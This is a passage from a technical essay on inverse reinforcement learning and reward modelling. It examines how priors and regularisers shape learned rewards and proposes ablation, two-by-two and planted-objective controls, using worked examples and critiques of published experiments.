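| Estimate, λ = 100 | 1.08 | −1.02 | −1 | 0.09 |
| Estimate, λ = 1 | 1.9 | −2 | −1 | 1.4 |
| Estimate, λ = 0.01 | 1.999 | −2.98 | −1 | 1.99 |

### Curvature as an amount of evidence

Each comparison adds p(1 − p) times the squared difference in the feature to the curvature, where p is the predicted probability of the choice. A comparison therefore adds very little when the choice is nearly certain, and nothing when the feature doesn't differ. At a weight of 2, p is 0.88 and each comparison adds about 0.105, so 86 of them add up to a curvature of about 9. The flowerbed choices are more one-sided, with p about 0.95, so each adds only 0.045 and 22 of them add up to about 1.

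Because curvatures add, ten times as many comparisons of the same kinds would give curvatures of 90, 10 and 0. With λ still at 1, the first two data weights would rise to 0.99 and 0.91, and the shed's would stay at 0.

For demonstrations, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) call the curvature the information that an environment provides (*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The demonstrations this measure picks out can be surprising. Their algorithm chooses where to watch the expert next, and it often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is worth more than another.

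### How many components the data determined

MacKay adds up the data weights and calls the total the number of good parameter measurements. In the example, the total is 1.4 out of 3 when λ is 1. It can't exceed 2, however small λ gets, because only two directions have any curvature. For a prior that is wider in some directions than in others, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) defines the number more generally, as the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix that turns the unpenalised estimate into the penalised one.

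The total is a useful summary for a model with thousands of parameters, but it doesn't show which components the data determined. Three components with data weights of 0.47 each would also add up to about 1.4, so a researcher who cares about the shed needs the shed's own weight.

A good fit helps even less. The quadratic loss exceeds its minimum by half the sum of h(θ − θ̂)² over the directions, and h = 0 for the shed's term. With λ = 0.01 the excess is about 0.0002, so the recovered reward predicts the person's choices almost as well as any reward could. It would predict them equally well with a shed weight of +50.

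Theoretical guarantees can have the same blind spot. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error of an IRL estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. However, they weight the error in each direction by the curvature in that direction, and their main theorem assumes that no direction is flat. They note that the analysis extends to problems with flat directions if one treats rewards that differ only along them as the same reward. The extended result therefore doesn't help anyone who wants to know about the shed.

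### Strength and influence

The researcher sets a regulariser's strength with a single number, λ, but the regulariser's influence, 1 − w, differs from one direction to another. At λ = 1 the influence is 0.1 on punctuality, 0.5 on the flowerbed and 1 on the shed. Reducing λ a hundredfold lowers the first two to about 0.001 and 0.01. The influence on the shed stays at 1 because the penalty alone determines the estimate in a flat direction, as it did in the corridor.

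Because w depends on the ratio of h to λ, λ means little without the curvature. Researchers often report that they used a weak regulariser, but that alone doesn't show how much it mattered. For example, recording a delay in minutes instead of hours multiplies h by 3,600, and the same λ then has almost no effect. Averaging the loss over the 108 comparisons instead of summing it would cut the data weights at λ = 1 to 0.08 for punctuality and 0.01 for the flowerbed. With λ fixed, more comparisons of the same kinds would then no longer raise these weights.

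What about λ = 0? The shed's weight then has no pull on it from either side, and gradient descent leaves it wherever it started. The starting point takes over as the prior. (Stopping early, as Xu and colleagues did, acts much like a positive λ, with training time in the place of 1/λ.)

In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) reran Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method and found that the starting reward mattered most. The method improved on it consistently, but only slightly. They suspected that a very restrictive prior was the cause. Slow convergence could also explain the result, since the output of a converged sampler should not depend on where it started, though they judged their runs long enough. They scored the resulting policies, which doesn't show how far the rewards themselves had moved.

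It is tempting to test for influence by varying λ and watching whether the estimate changes. The formula shows why this can mislead. For a small proportional change in λ, the estimate changes at the rate

λ × dθ/dλ = −w(1 − w)(θ̂ − θ₀).

This rate is zero when w is 0 or 1, or when the reference equals the best-fitting value. Between λ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the punctuality weight barely changes because the comparisons determine it. The shed's weight doesn't change at all, but that is because the comparisons don't determine it. A researcher who saw only the estimates might well conclude that the shed's weight was the most robust finding of the three.

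Setting λ from the data doesn't help. MacKay's rule sets λ so that λ times the total squared distance between estimate and reference equals the sum of the data weights. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) applies a rule of this kind to the last layer of a neural network. In the route example, MacKay's rule gives a λ of about 0.66. The shed adds nothing to either side of the equation, so the strength of its prior depends only on punctuality and the flowerbed, and its estimate is still −1.

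### Moving the reference

A better measure is how far the estimate moves when the reference moves. With λ = 1, if all three reference weights rise by 1, the estimates rise by 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which are the values of 1 − w.

Economists also need to tell whether estimates from large models of the economy come from the data or from the prior. In *Measuring prior sensitivity and prior informativeness in large Bayesian models*, Müller (2012) bases his measures on the derivative of the posterior mean with respect to the prior mean, which in the Gaussian case equals the ratio of posterior to prior variance. He objects to the usual practice of widening every prior at once and checking whether the results change, because the priors on different parameters can interact.

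Reward learning has this problem when two features always occur together. Suppose every route past a school also crosses a bridge. The person's choices then determine the sum of the two weights precisely, say at −4, but give no information about their difference. If the prior's reference values are −1 and −1, the estimates are −2 and −2. Both have moved well away from the prior, so both look learned. If the reference values are instead 1 for the school and −3 for the bridge, the same choices give estimates of 0 and −4, and the robot is indifferent to passing schools.

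Raising both references by 1 leaves the estimates almost unchanged, since the data determine their sum well, but raising one reference and lowering the other shifts the estimates by about the same amounts. A test that shifts all the references together would therefore miss the prior's influence.

Müller's example comes from a model with 36 estimated parameters, one of which measures how rarely wages adjust. This parameter had a prior mean of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and its estimate was 0.70. Moving its own prior mean shifted the estimate 0.43 times as far. Once Müller took the priors on the other parameters into account, the prior's share of the information was 0.75, even though a move of two standard deviations from the prior mean looks like the effect of the data.

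Adding the same amount to a language-model reward model's scores for every answer to a prompt doesn't change how well the model fits comparisons between those answers. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) removes this freedom by adding a penalty of η times the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, where η is small. Suppose a network is flexible enough to score each answer freely, and the data support a gap of 1.2 between two answers. The penalty makes their scores 0.6 and −0.6, and a much smaller η would give the same scores. This is harmless for ranking answers to a single prompt. But two excellent answers to one question and two dreadful answers to another could get the same pair of scores, so a comparison across prompts would partly reflect the penalty.

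*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a reward model that comes close to measuring influence as it trains. The model has many output heads, and a penalty pulls each head towards its own random initialisation. In the quadratic picture, two heads whose references differ by 1 end up differing by 1 − w, so they agree where the comparisons determine the score and otherwise keep their initial disagreement. A second penalty centres every head's scores around zero to stop arbitrary offsets from inflating the disagreement. Because all the heads share that reference, their agreement about the offset isn't evidence about it.

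### Where the approximation fails

Real losses aren't exactly quadratic. With the full Bradley–Terry loss and λ = 1, the punctuality estimate changes by less than 0.01, but the flowerbed estimate is −2.2 instead of −2. Closer to the reference, the model predicts less one-sided choices, so the loss curves more sharply and the data influence the estimate more than the curvature at the best fit suggests. If the reference moves slightly, the flowerbed estimate now moves 0.34 times as far, instead of 0.5 times.

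If the person had avoided the flowerbed all 22 times, there would be no best fit to expand around, because the loss would keep falling as the weight went to minus infinity, and its curvature would shrink to zero. The comparisons would still be informative, and the penalised estimate would be about −2.6. Müller notes that curvature at the peak describes the likelihood only locally, while moving the prior mean tests its overall shape.

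The quadratic approximation is more reliable close to the best fit. For IRL with known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound how quickly the curvature can change, so the approximation holds up to constant factors within a region whose size they calculate. For the same reason, Villin and colleagues' guarantee applies only after a warm-up period of data collection.

In some methods the data term has no curvature at all. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, analyse imitation learning with a penalty of c times the squared reward, averaged over the expert's and the learner's behaviour. With the learner's policy held fixed, the rest of the objective is a straight line in the reward, and without the penalty the best reward would be infinite. With it, the best reward for an action is

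(1/c) × (expert's frequency − learner's frequency)/(expert's frequency + learner's frequency).

The demonstrations determine the sign and relative size of every reward, and the penalty determines the scale. An action that the expert takes three times as often as the learner earns a reward of 0.5 when c is 1 and 5 when c is 0.1. Because h is zero here, the formula for w would attribute none of the estimate to the demonstrations.

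Neural networks pose a different problem because their parameters aren't components of the reward. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports that training typically produces a few large curvatures and leaves the rest near zero. Some of the directions with near-zero curvature are harmless because moving along them changes no scores, but others change scores only outside the training data. The curvatures don't distinguish the two kinds, so a researcher has to move the reference, retrain, and compare the rewards on the inputs that matter. Retraining can also end in a different minimum, which the quadratic approximation doesn't account for.

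With penalties that force exact zeros, the estimate is no longer a weighted average. If λ times the absolute distance from the reference replaces the squared penalty, each estimate moves from its best-fitting value towards the reference by λ/h, stopping if it gets there. At λ = 1 the flowerbed estimate is −2, as before, and it stays there if its reference moves from −1 to +1. The penalty has pulled the estimate one unit from −3, even though its lack of movement suggests that the prior has no influence. At λ = 3 the estimate equals the reference and follows it one for one, as it would in a flat direction, until the reference goes above 0 or below −6. Distinguishing weak evidence from none therefore requires a large enough move of the reference.

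## Removing, weakening and replacing the prior

Most papers test a prior by ablation: they rerun the method with the prior changed and compare the results. A researcher can remove the regulariser, vary its strength, replace the reference reward with a different one, or run the method with the prior but no informative data. Few papers change the reference reward and measure how far the recovered reward moves with it.

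The delivery robot example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose the person's true weights are 2 for punctuality, −3 for the flowerbed and −1 for the shed, so the prior happens to be exactly right about the shed.

| Run | Punctuality | Flowerbed | Shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Full method, λ = 1 | 1.9 | −2 | −1 |
| Regulariser removed, weights starting at 0 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
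| Regulariser weakened to λ = 0.01 | 2.0 | −2.98 | −1 |
| Reference replaced by 1, −1 and +1 | 1.9 | −2 | 1 |
| Prior alone | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Removing the regulariser improves two of the weights but spoils the third, the shed's, and the robot now drives through the shed. A researcher who counts complaints would probably conclude that the method depends on its prior, which is true for the shed. Weakening the regulariser reveals nothing about the shed, because its weight lies in a flat direction, where the data do not constrain it. Replacing the reference does reveal the dependence, because the shed's weight changes sign with the reference. The prior alone has the right sign for all three weights, so it would pass any test that only checks whether the robot avoids flowerbeds.

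Removing a prior shows whether it helped. If the results get worse, the prior supplied something that the data did not, though the data may also have supplied a lot. If the results stay the same, either the data were sufficient or something else, such as the starting point, made up for the missing prior.

Theory also predicts that removing a good prior will make the learned reward worse. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a set of likely rewards, such as all the sparse ones, which contains the true reward with probability 1 − δ. If the learner returns a member of this set whenever one fits the behaviour, and all the members that fit are equivalent for the purpose at hand, then the learned reward is equivalent to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. More demonstrations do not reduce δ, the chance that the prior is wrong.

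### A collapse that does not mean the data did nothing

A method's score can fall to almost zero without its prior even when the prior could not have contained the answer, so such a collapse does not show that the result came entirely from the prior. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) found an example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their method is meant to infer rewards from people who plan badly in ways that nobody has specified, so it learns a planner as well as the reward. The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs behaviour.

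This cannot work without further assumptions, because someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative, and a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce any behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrators are close to optimal. Before using any demonstrations, they train the planner to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies. They infer rewards with the planner held fixed, then adjust the planner and rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrated policies.

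The demonstrators were simulated agents in random 14-by-14 gridworlds, each with seven squares that carry a reward or a penalty. One agent was optimal and five had biases:

- The naive agent overvalues immediate rewards and gives in to temptations on its way to a larger reward.
- The sophisticated agent has the same weakness but foresees it, and takes a detour around the temptation.
- The myopic agent plans only a few steps ahead.
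- The overconfident agent underestimates its chance of slipping into a penalty.
- The underconfident agent overestimates that chance.

Each of the six demonstrators also had a noisy version, making twelve in total. Shah and colleagues scored an inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

| Planner | Average over twelve demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Noisy but otherwise unbiased demonstrator |
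|---|---|---|---|
| Starts optimal, then adapts to the demonstrations | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Starts optimal and stays fixed | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| No optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Without the optimal start, the method scored near zero, about what a random reward would earn, because positive and negative rewards roughly balance in these gridworlds. It had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted. But the optimal start came from other, randomly generated gridworlds, so it contained no information about which squares the demonstrators liked. With no demonstrations, the method would have had to guess the rewards, which would also have earned about zero. Almost all of the 86.4% therefore required both the prior and the data.

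The 2.6% is identical for all twelve demonstrators, down to the margin of error. If the inferred rewards had depended on the demonstrations at all, the scores would surely have varied a little. The likeliest explanation is that the planner learned to reproduce the behaviour by itself and left the rewards at their random starting values. It reproduced the behaviour well, too. On new maps with the same rewards, the version without the optimal start predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with it. A researcher who chose between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with the useless rewards. (Shah and colleagues also tried alternating between planner and rewards instead of training them together, and a number in their text suggests that the labels of the two versions may be swapped in their results. Both versions score close to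 zero without the optimal start.)

The second row of the table comes from a planner that the demonstrations could not change. This did no harm when the demonstrator was optimal. With a noisy demonstrator, the score was only 8.5%, because the method could only treat mistakes as preferences. Letting the demonstrations change the planner raised the score to 91.3%, so here the data corrected a wrong prior.

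This prior is a starting point, so it has no coefficient to vary. Filan, interviewing Shah about the paper for a podcast, suggested penalising the planner's distance from the optimal planner instead. Shah agreed that an explicit penalty would be easier to control, and said that starting there was just the first approach he thought of.

### A shopkeeper with a prior

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, put the prior on the cost itself and give it a visible coefficient. Their method looks for the cost c, a number for each state and action, that minimises

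α‖c − ĉ‖² + [ρ_c(π_E) − ρ*_c]

Here ĉ is the prior cost and α is the regularisation strength. ρ_c(π_E) is the expert's expected discounted cost under the cost function c, and ρ*_c is the lowest that any policy could achieve. The bracket is zero if the expert is optimal under c and positive otherwise, so the method can learn from experts who make mistakes. The algorithm also learns an apprentice policy that minimises the learned cost.

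Junca and Leiva's main example is a shop that can hold up to 15 units of a product. Each day the shopkeeper checks the stock and orders more, and customers then ask for about 10 units on average. The cost depends on the price of ordering a unit, the price of holding one, and the sale price. They built a suboptimal expert by giving it the wrong costs. Its holding cost is far too high, so it keeps too little stock. They then ran the method with α = 0.1.

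| | Order | Holding | Sale | Distance from the true costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 3 | 0.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Costs the expert acts on | 5 | 8 | 15 | 7.76 |
| Prior | 4 | 2 | 14 | 2.06 |
| Recovered | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 | 2.05 |

The last column is the straight-line distance between the three numbers and the true ones. The recovered costs are as far from the truth as the prior was, and only 0.68 from the prior. The order cost moved towards the truth, while the holding cost moved away from it, in the direction of the expert's mistake. Over all 136 combinations of stock level and order size, the costs implied by the three recovered numbers are about 3% closer to the truth than the prior's.

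A short calculation shows why the recovered costs stay near the prior. Setting the gradient of Junca and Leiva's objective with respect to c to zero gives

c(s,a) = ĉ(s,a) + [μ_A(s,a) − μ_E(s,a)] / 2α

as long as the costs stay within the limits of −1 and 1 to which the method scales them. Here μ_A and μ_E are the shares of discounted time that the apprentice and the expert spend on action a in state s. The demonstrations make an action cheaper where the expert takes it more often than the apprentice, and dearer where the expert takes it less often. Where neither ever takes it, the learned cost is exactly the prior cost. If expert and apprentice each order a fixed amount at every stock level, at most 32 of the 136 costs can differ from the prior. Junca and Leiva obtain their three recovered numbers by fitting a line to all 136 costs with equal weight, so the entries that the demonstrations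 never touched dominate the fit.

The apprentice did better than the recovered costs might suggest. It restocks to 14 units, as the optimal policy does, except at the five highest stock levels. Junca and Leiva take this to show that the method can recover a near-optimal policy. To credit the demonstrations rather than the prior, one would also need to know which policy is optimal under the prior costs of 4, 2 and 14. Computing that policy takes a few lines of code, but Junca and Leiva do not report it or any other prior-only run.

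### Two sweeps and a half-marked map

Junca and Leiva vary the prior's accuracy. They switch to an optimal expert, keep α at 0.1, and make the prior by adding random errors to the true costs. The largest possible error grows from 0 to 100% of each cost over 100 steps, with five random draws at each step. The learned cost gets steadily further from the true cost as the prior gets worse, which shows that the prior affects the result even when the expert is optimal.

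The sweep could have shown how much the prior matters. If the learned cost's error grows as fast as the prior's, the demonstrations are correcting none of the error, and if it grows half as fast, they are correcting half. Junca and Leiva plot the learned cost's error without the prior's, so readers have to work out the comparison themselves. Their average recovered costs are less useful here because the random errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so even a method that simply copied the prior would look accurate when averaged over enough draws. The sweep's range of errors is also small compared with the error in the main experiment, where the prior's holding cost was 2 instead of 0.5, an error of 300%.

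In their other sweep, Junca and Leiva raise α from 0 to 0.5 with the suboptimal expert, this time using the true cost as the prior. The learned cost approaches the true cost as α rises, and they conclude that regularisation significantly improves the recovered costs. But a larger α pulls the learned cost towards the prior whether or not the prior is correct. The experiment was meant to test whether a correct prior can help when the expert is poor, and it shows that it can. It doesn't show that the method finds true costs, since using the prior alone would have scored perfectly.

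The apprentice beat the expert at every α tested, and its performance hardly changed with α even though the learned costs were quite different. A paper that reported only the apprentice's performance would not have shown the prior's effect on the cost.

The gridworld experiment is closer to what a practitioner would face. Obstacles cost 1, goals cost −1 and all other squares cost 0. Wind sometimes blows the agent off course. The prior marks a random half of the obstacles and a random half of the goals, and sets all remaining squares to zero. As α increases, the learned cost map has more squares near zero and shows the main obstacles more accurately. When α is too large, the map loses structure that the prior left out.

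This design separates the influence of the demonstrations from that of the prior unusually well, because the unmarked obstacles and goals form a test set. If an unmarked obstacle is assigned a high cost, that cost must come from the demonstrations. Near-zero costs on ordinary squares are much weaker evidence, since the prior already had all of those squares right. Junca and Leiva show the maps as pictures and do not score marked and unmarked squares separately, although their data would allow it.

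Weakening the prior in this experiment also makes the estimate depend more on the random starting costs, because the algorithm returns the average of all its steps. With the paper's step size and number of steps, about 43% of the random start would remain in a flat direction at α = 0.001, compared with about 0.5% at α = 0.1. Averaging over 20 runs cancels some of this. The rest of the estimate in such a direction is the prior shrunk by almost half, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of the data.

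### Circular priors

Junca and Leiva insist that the prior must not come from the demonstrations. A shopkeeper's prior can come from market prices or the size of the storeroom, but not from watching the expert's orders. Their reason is that a researcher could otherwise fit a cost to the demonstrations, so that the expert is optimal under it, and then use that cost as ĉ. Setting c = ĉ would make both terms of the objective zero for every α, so the method would return its own input. A sweep of α would then produce a flat line, which could be mistaken for robustness.

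Circularity also makes the estimate look more certain than it is. In the delivery example, the choices about punctuality contribute a curvature of 9. If a researcher used them to build a prior of strength 9 and then fitted the same choices again, the curvature would appear to be 18, even though the person made only 86 choices. Using one part of the data for the prior and the other for the fit avoids this.

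Milder forms, such as watching the recordings before deciding which features to include, are harder to notice. A prior can also be independent of the demonstrations and still be too close to the answer. In the sweep of α, Junca and Leiva's prior did not depend on the expert, but it was identical to the benchmark they used to measure success.

### Replacing the reference

If the data determine a reward, they should override a wrong reference, and different references should lead to much the same result. Koev (2026) compares references in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, but hopes the results will differ. Recordings of traffic mix drivers of every kind, so Koev wants the reference to determine how considerate a self-driving car is.

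The recordings come from simulated drivers at a junction without traffic lights. A third are egoistic and care about their own progress, a third are altruistic and care about their effect on other cars, and a third are prosocial and weigh the two equally. The reference reward for a target angle φ is

R = cos(φ) · r_own + sin(φ) · r_social

with φ at 0° for egoistic, 45° for prosocial and 90° for altruistic driving. Koev adds the average of (r − λR)² over the recorded moves to the objective of IQ-Learn, an IRL method that derives the reward r from learned Q-values.

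On a seven-by-seven grid, the same recordings produced three different driving behaviors depending on the reference, so the recordings evidently didn't determine which behavior was learned. With the egoistic reference, the car drove through at full speed regardless of traffic. With the prosocial one, it stopped when another car was close. With the altruistic one, it stopped before the junction and never crossed.

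A removal test that compared only the altruistic reference with no reference would have missed the prior's effect, because the car stopped and never crossed in both cases. The results also matched on a smaller grid.

Koev also varies λ from 0 to 5 with the egoistic reference. Up to 0.5 the car still did not cross, at 0.7 its behaviour began to change in some runs, and from 1 upwards it always drove through. Koev treats λ as the regularisation strength, but in the formula as printed λ multiplies the reference and the weight of the penalty stays at 1. Setting λ to 0 therefore pulls the reward towards zero instead of removing the penalty, and the sweep only scales the reference. The jump in behaviour at 0.7 need not mean that the learned reward jumped. A policy changes only when one action overtakes another in value, so a gradual change in the reward can have no visible effect over a wide range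 of λ and then change the behaviour abruptly.

The thesis also contains something close to a prior-only run. For the traffic simulator, the most realistic of the three environments, Koev produced the recordings by training agents directly on the reference rewards. The behavior of these agents shows what each reference reward produces without demonstrations.

| Reference | Arrivals, reference only | Arrivals, with recordings | Collisions, reference only | Collisions, with recordings |
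|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 70% | 55% | 29% | 29% |
| Prosocial | 54% | 46% | 25% | 23% |
| Altruistic | 0% | 1% | 29% | 11% |
| None | | 24% | | 18% |

Koev interprets the results as showing that the car learns driving skill from the recordings and only its social attitude from the reference. The evidence is the prosocial car's lower collision rate, 23% against 25%, but the rates vary by about two points between random seeds. The reference also contains a good deal of driving skill itself, because r_own rewards progress and penalises crashes. The clearest sign that the recordings have an effect is that the altruistic car's collision rate falls from 29% to 11%. But the reference-only agents learned by trial and error in the simulator with a different algorithm, which may account for some of that difference. A clean prior-only run would keep the training setup the same and remove only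 the recordings.

A deliberately wrong reference is a harder test. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, report that their method tolerates a reference with its sign reversed. (This is a different Cao from the one behind the identifiability result.) They write the reward as a sum

r(s,a) = r⁰(s,a) + r′(s,a)

in which r⁰ is a fixed prior reward and r′ is a correction learned from preferences between short clips of a robot's behaviour. The prior can be a hand-written rule, a program by the language model GPT-5, or a reward that an earlier IRL run learned from demonstrations. The last of these is not circular, because the preferences are separate data. When a robot succeeds despite a reversed prior, the preferences must have done the work, and no removal test could show that so directly.

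Cao and colleagues derive the method from a squared penalty on the correction r′, but in practice they scale the prior r⁰ to a standard deviation of 1 and restrict r′ to values between −1 and 1. The preferences can therefore reverse the sign of a typical prior value but not of an extreme one.

One of their comparisons shows that how a prior is used can matter as much as what it contains. On a button-pressing task, the same demonstration-based reward led to 20% success as a starting point for further training on preferences and 100% as the fixed term r⁰. A removal test on the starting-point version would have made the prior look far less useful than it was.

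### Four runs instead of two

Removing the prior compares two runs on real data, one with the prior and one without. Repeating both with uninformative data adds a prior-only run and a run with neither, which completes a two-by-two design. Researchers can then measure the data's contribution both with the prior and without it. Making the data uninformative needs care, because random choices are evidence that people are indifferent between the options.

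The table shows four results that a researcher might get, assuming that the run with neither ingredient scores low.

| Prior and data | Prior only | Data only | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The prior is enough, and the score gives no sign that the data contributed |
| High | Low | High | The data are enough |
| High | Low | Low | The method needs both |
| High | High | High | Either is enough, so the score cannot show which one produced the learned reward |

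The run with neither the data nor the prior provides the baseline for the other runs. With only a constant reward, the simulated robot Hopper earned about a third of the expert's score, so a prior-only run with the same score would be no evidence that the prior contained useful information.

The third row of the table is a case of interaction, where the effect of one ingredient depends on the other. Its size is

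(prior and data) − (prior only) − (data only) + (neither)

and it is zero if the two contributions simply add up. For the planner that starts optimal, the scores are 86.4 with both and 2.6 with the data only, and presumably about 0 in the other two cells, which Shah and colleagues did not run. The interaction is therefore about 84 points, nearly the whole score. To ask what percentage of such a result came from the prior makes as much sense as asking what percentage of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

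Interaction can also be negative, when prior and data supply the same thing. The egoistic driver arrived 55% of the time with both, 70% with the reference only and 24% with the recordings only. Unless a car with neither would arrive more than 39% of the time, the two overlap. (Two thirds of the recorded drivers cared about other traffic, so it isn't surprising that adding them slowed an egoistic car down.)

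Claims that two components interact often come without a run that lacks both. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) says that combining a learned reward with prior knowledge about a task's subtasks produces a "1+1>2" effect. The prior there guides the policy, not the reward. Replacing the learned reward in one run and removing the subtask prior in another both make learning worse, which shows that each component is useful when the other is present. No run drops both, so the gains might only be additive.

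Three of the four cells are sometimes enough to bound the interaction. In Xu and colleagues' pick-up-and-carry task, the success rates were 52.3% with both ingredients, 6.0% with the prior only and 42.4% with the demonstrations only. The missing rate, with neither ingredient, can't be negative, so the interaction is at least 3.9 points. But that is a small effect to estimate from four noisy rates. If each rate has an independent standard error of 2 points, the interaction has a standard error of 4 points.

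When a language model writes the reward, the prior-only cell is easy to run. Sapora and colleagues would only have had to ask the model for a reward based on the instruction, without demonstrations. This run would be especially useful for the parts of the reward that demonstrations cannot determine. When GRACE's default rewards led some agents to fail, Sapora and colleagues told the model to add shaping terms that guide an agent towards the goal. If those terms are potential shaping, they lie in a flat direction, and the model could have written them just as well without expert demonstrations.

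The design works best when the score is the learned reward, compared component by component, which requires knowing the true reward. The delivery robot's weights, with punctuality first and the shed last, are 1.9, −2 and −1 with both the prior and the data; 1, −1 and −1 with only the prior; 2, −3 and 0 with only the data; and all zero with neither. The shed's weight is the same with and without the data, whether or not the prior is present, so the data contributed nothing to it. The data raise the weight on punctuality by 2 without the prior but by only 0.9 with it, because the prior had already raised it to 1, half the weight learned from the data alone. A single score for the robot's routes would combine these two findings.

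## Scrambling the data and planting a known objective

The prior-only run in the two-by-two design shows what a method returns without informative data. Researchers can also give the method data from an agent with a different objective. A recovered reward is evidence about an agent only if the method would have returned a different reward had the agent's objective been different.

This principle comes from the philosophy of testing. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed the claim's flaws if it had any. A close fit between claim and data is weak evidence if the fit would have been close even if the claim were false. If a method would return the goal reward even for a robot that wandered around the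 corridor at random, we learn nothing about a robot that walks right when the method returns the goal reward for it.

### A precedent from image classification

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a neural network to its classification. People had mostly judged these maps by whether they looked sensible.

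The first test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new maps with the originals. The second randomly permutes the training labels and trains a fresh network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. That network does no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change greatly in both tests.

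When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers, maps made from the plain gradient of its output changed, as did maps from a method called GradCAM. Maps from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same however many layers they randomised. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces strikingly similar pictures.

For some other methods, the result depended on how similarity was measured. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies a gradient by the image, so the outline of a bird remains visible even after much of the network has been randomized. The maps before and after still correlate well if the sign of each pixel's score is ignored, but with signs included, the correlation falls to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that a map that doesn't depend on the weights can still reflect the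 network's architecture, which they describe as a prior. Researchers still use the weight test, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### Controls for reward learning

The same approach works for rewards. The last column of the table shows the result of each control for the delivery robot, calculated using the weighted-average formula with λ = 1. The real choices gave weights of 1.9 for punctuality, −2 for the flowerbed and −1 for the shed.

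| Control | Result if the data drive the answer | Result if the prior does | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss preference labels | Weights near zero | Same reward as with the real labels | 0.04, −0.15, −1 |
| Demonstrations from a random agent | A reward that makes all moves equally good | The expected objective | (no demonstrations) |
| Data from an agent with the opposite objective | The signs reverse | Same reward as before | −1.7, 1, −1 |
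| Data from an agent with an unrelated objective | The other objective, or weights near zero if no feature can express it | The expected objective | 0.04, −0.15, −1 |
| Planted objective of 2, −3 and +1, which contradicts the prior on the shed | The planted objective | The prior's objective | 1.9, −2, −1 |

The first two weights change under every control that changes the person's choices. The shed's weight stays at −1 throughout, even when the planted objective favors driving through sheds, so none of it came from the choices.

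Permuting the labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did, can leave the original preference in the data. Suppose the researcher records each of the 86 punctuality choices as "picked the punctual route" or "picked the late one". Permuting those labels still leaves 76 punctual choices out of 86, so the method returns the same weight as before. A reward model has the same problem if the longer answer always comes first in the file and people usually prefer it. Tossing a coin to pick the winner of each pair avoids this.

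Repeating the coin tosses also shows how much the weights vary by chance. The punctuality weight would scatter around 0.04 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the estimate of 1.9 from the real data is far outside the range that random labels produce.

When the agent acts at random, the right answer is hard to recognise. Suppose the corridor robot moves left or right with equal probability, the observer knows this exactly, and a vanishingly small squared penalty pulls the estimate towards the goal reward. The method then returns 0.95 for entering square 4 and between 0.07 and 0.11 for every other move. This reward correctly predicts random movement, because it makes the two moves equally good in every square. Even bumping the wall forever is worth as much as walking to square 4. But the numbers look so much like the prior that most people would take them for the goal reward with a little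 noise.

A random agent is also a fairly weak control, because almost any competent behaviour differs from random behaviour. A reward learned from a careful driver might only detect smooth steering. It would distinguish that driver from one who steers randomly, but not from a careful driver heading somewhere else. Demonstrations from a skilled agent with an unrelated objective would expose this failure. An agent with the opposite objective is easier to simulate, but it tests only whether the method can reverse the signs in the learned reward.

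### Planting an objective

When researchers plant an objective, they choose a reward, generate behaviour from it, and check whether the method recovers it. The result means very little if the planted reward agrees with the prior. Write θ* for a planted weight, and suppose there is enough data for the best-fitting value to equal it. The weighted-average formula then gives

θ − θ* = (1 − w)(θ₀ − θ*).

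If the reference θ₀ equals θ*, the error is zero for every data weight w, including w = 0, so a method that ignored the data would get a perfect score. Junca and Leiva's sweep of α had this flaw, because its prior was the true cost.

If the reference and the planted weight differ, dividing the error by the gap between them gives 1 − w, the prior's influence. Researchers can create the gap by changing either the agent or the prior. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues changed the prior by reversing the sign of its reward. The gap has to include the components that matter, because a planted person who disagreed with the prior only about punctuality would reveal nothing about the shed.

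Agents with a planted objective usually follow the behavioural model that the method assumes, including its temperature. Success in this test therefore shows that the method can recover a reward when behaviour fits that model. When the method is applied to real people, it may treat their mistakes as preferences.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

To score a planted test, researchers have to measure how close the recovered reward is to the true one. They usually use correlation, because scale and added constants don't affect it. But potential shaping does, which makes correlation badly misleading in the corridor. The correlations below are with the goal reward, over the six possible moves.

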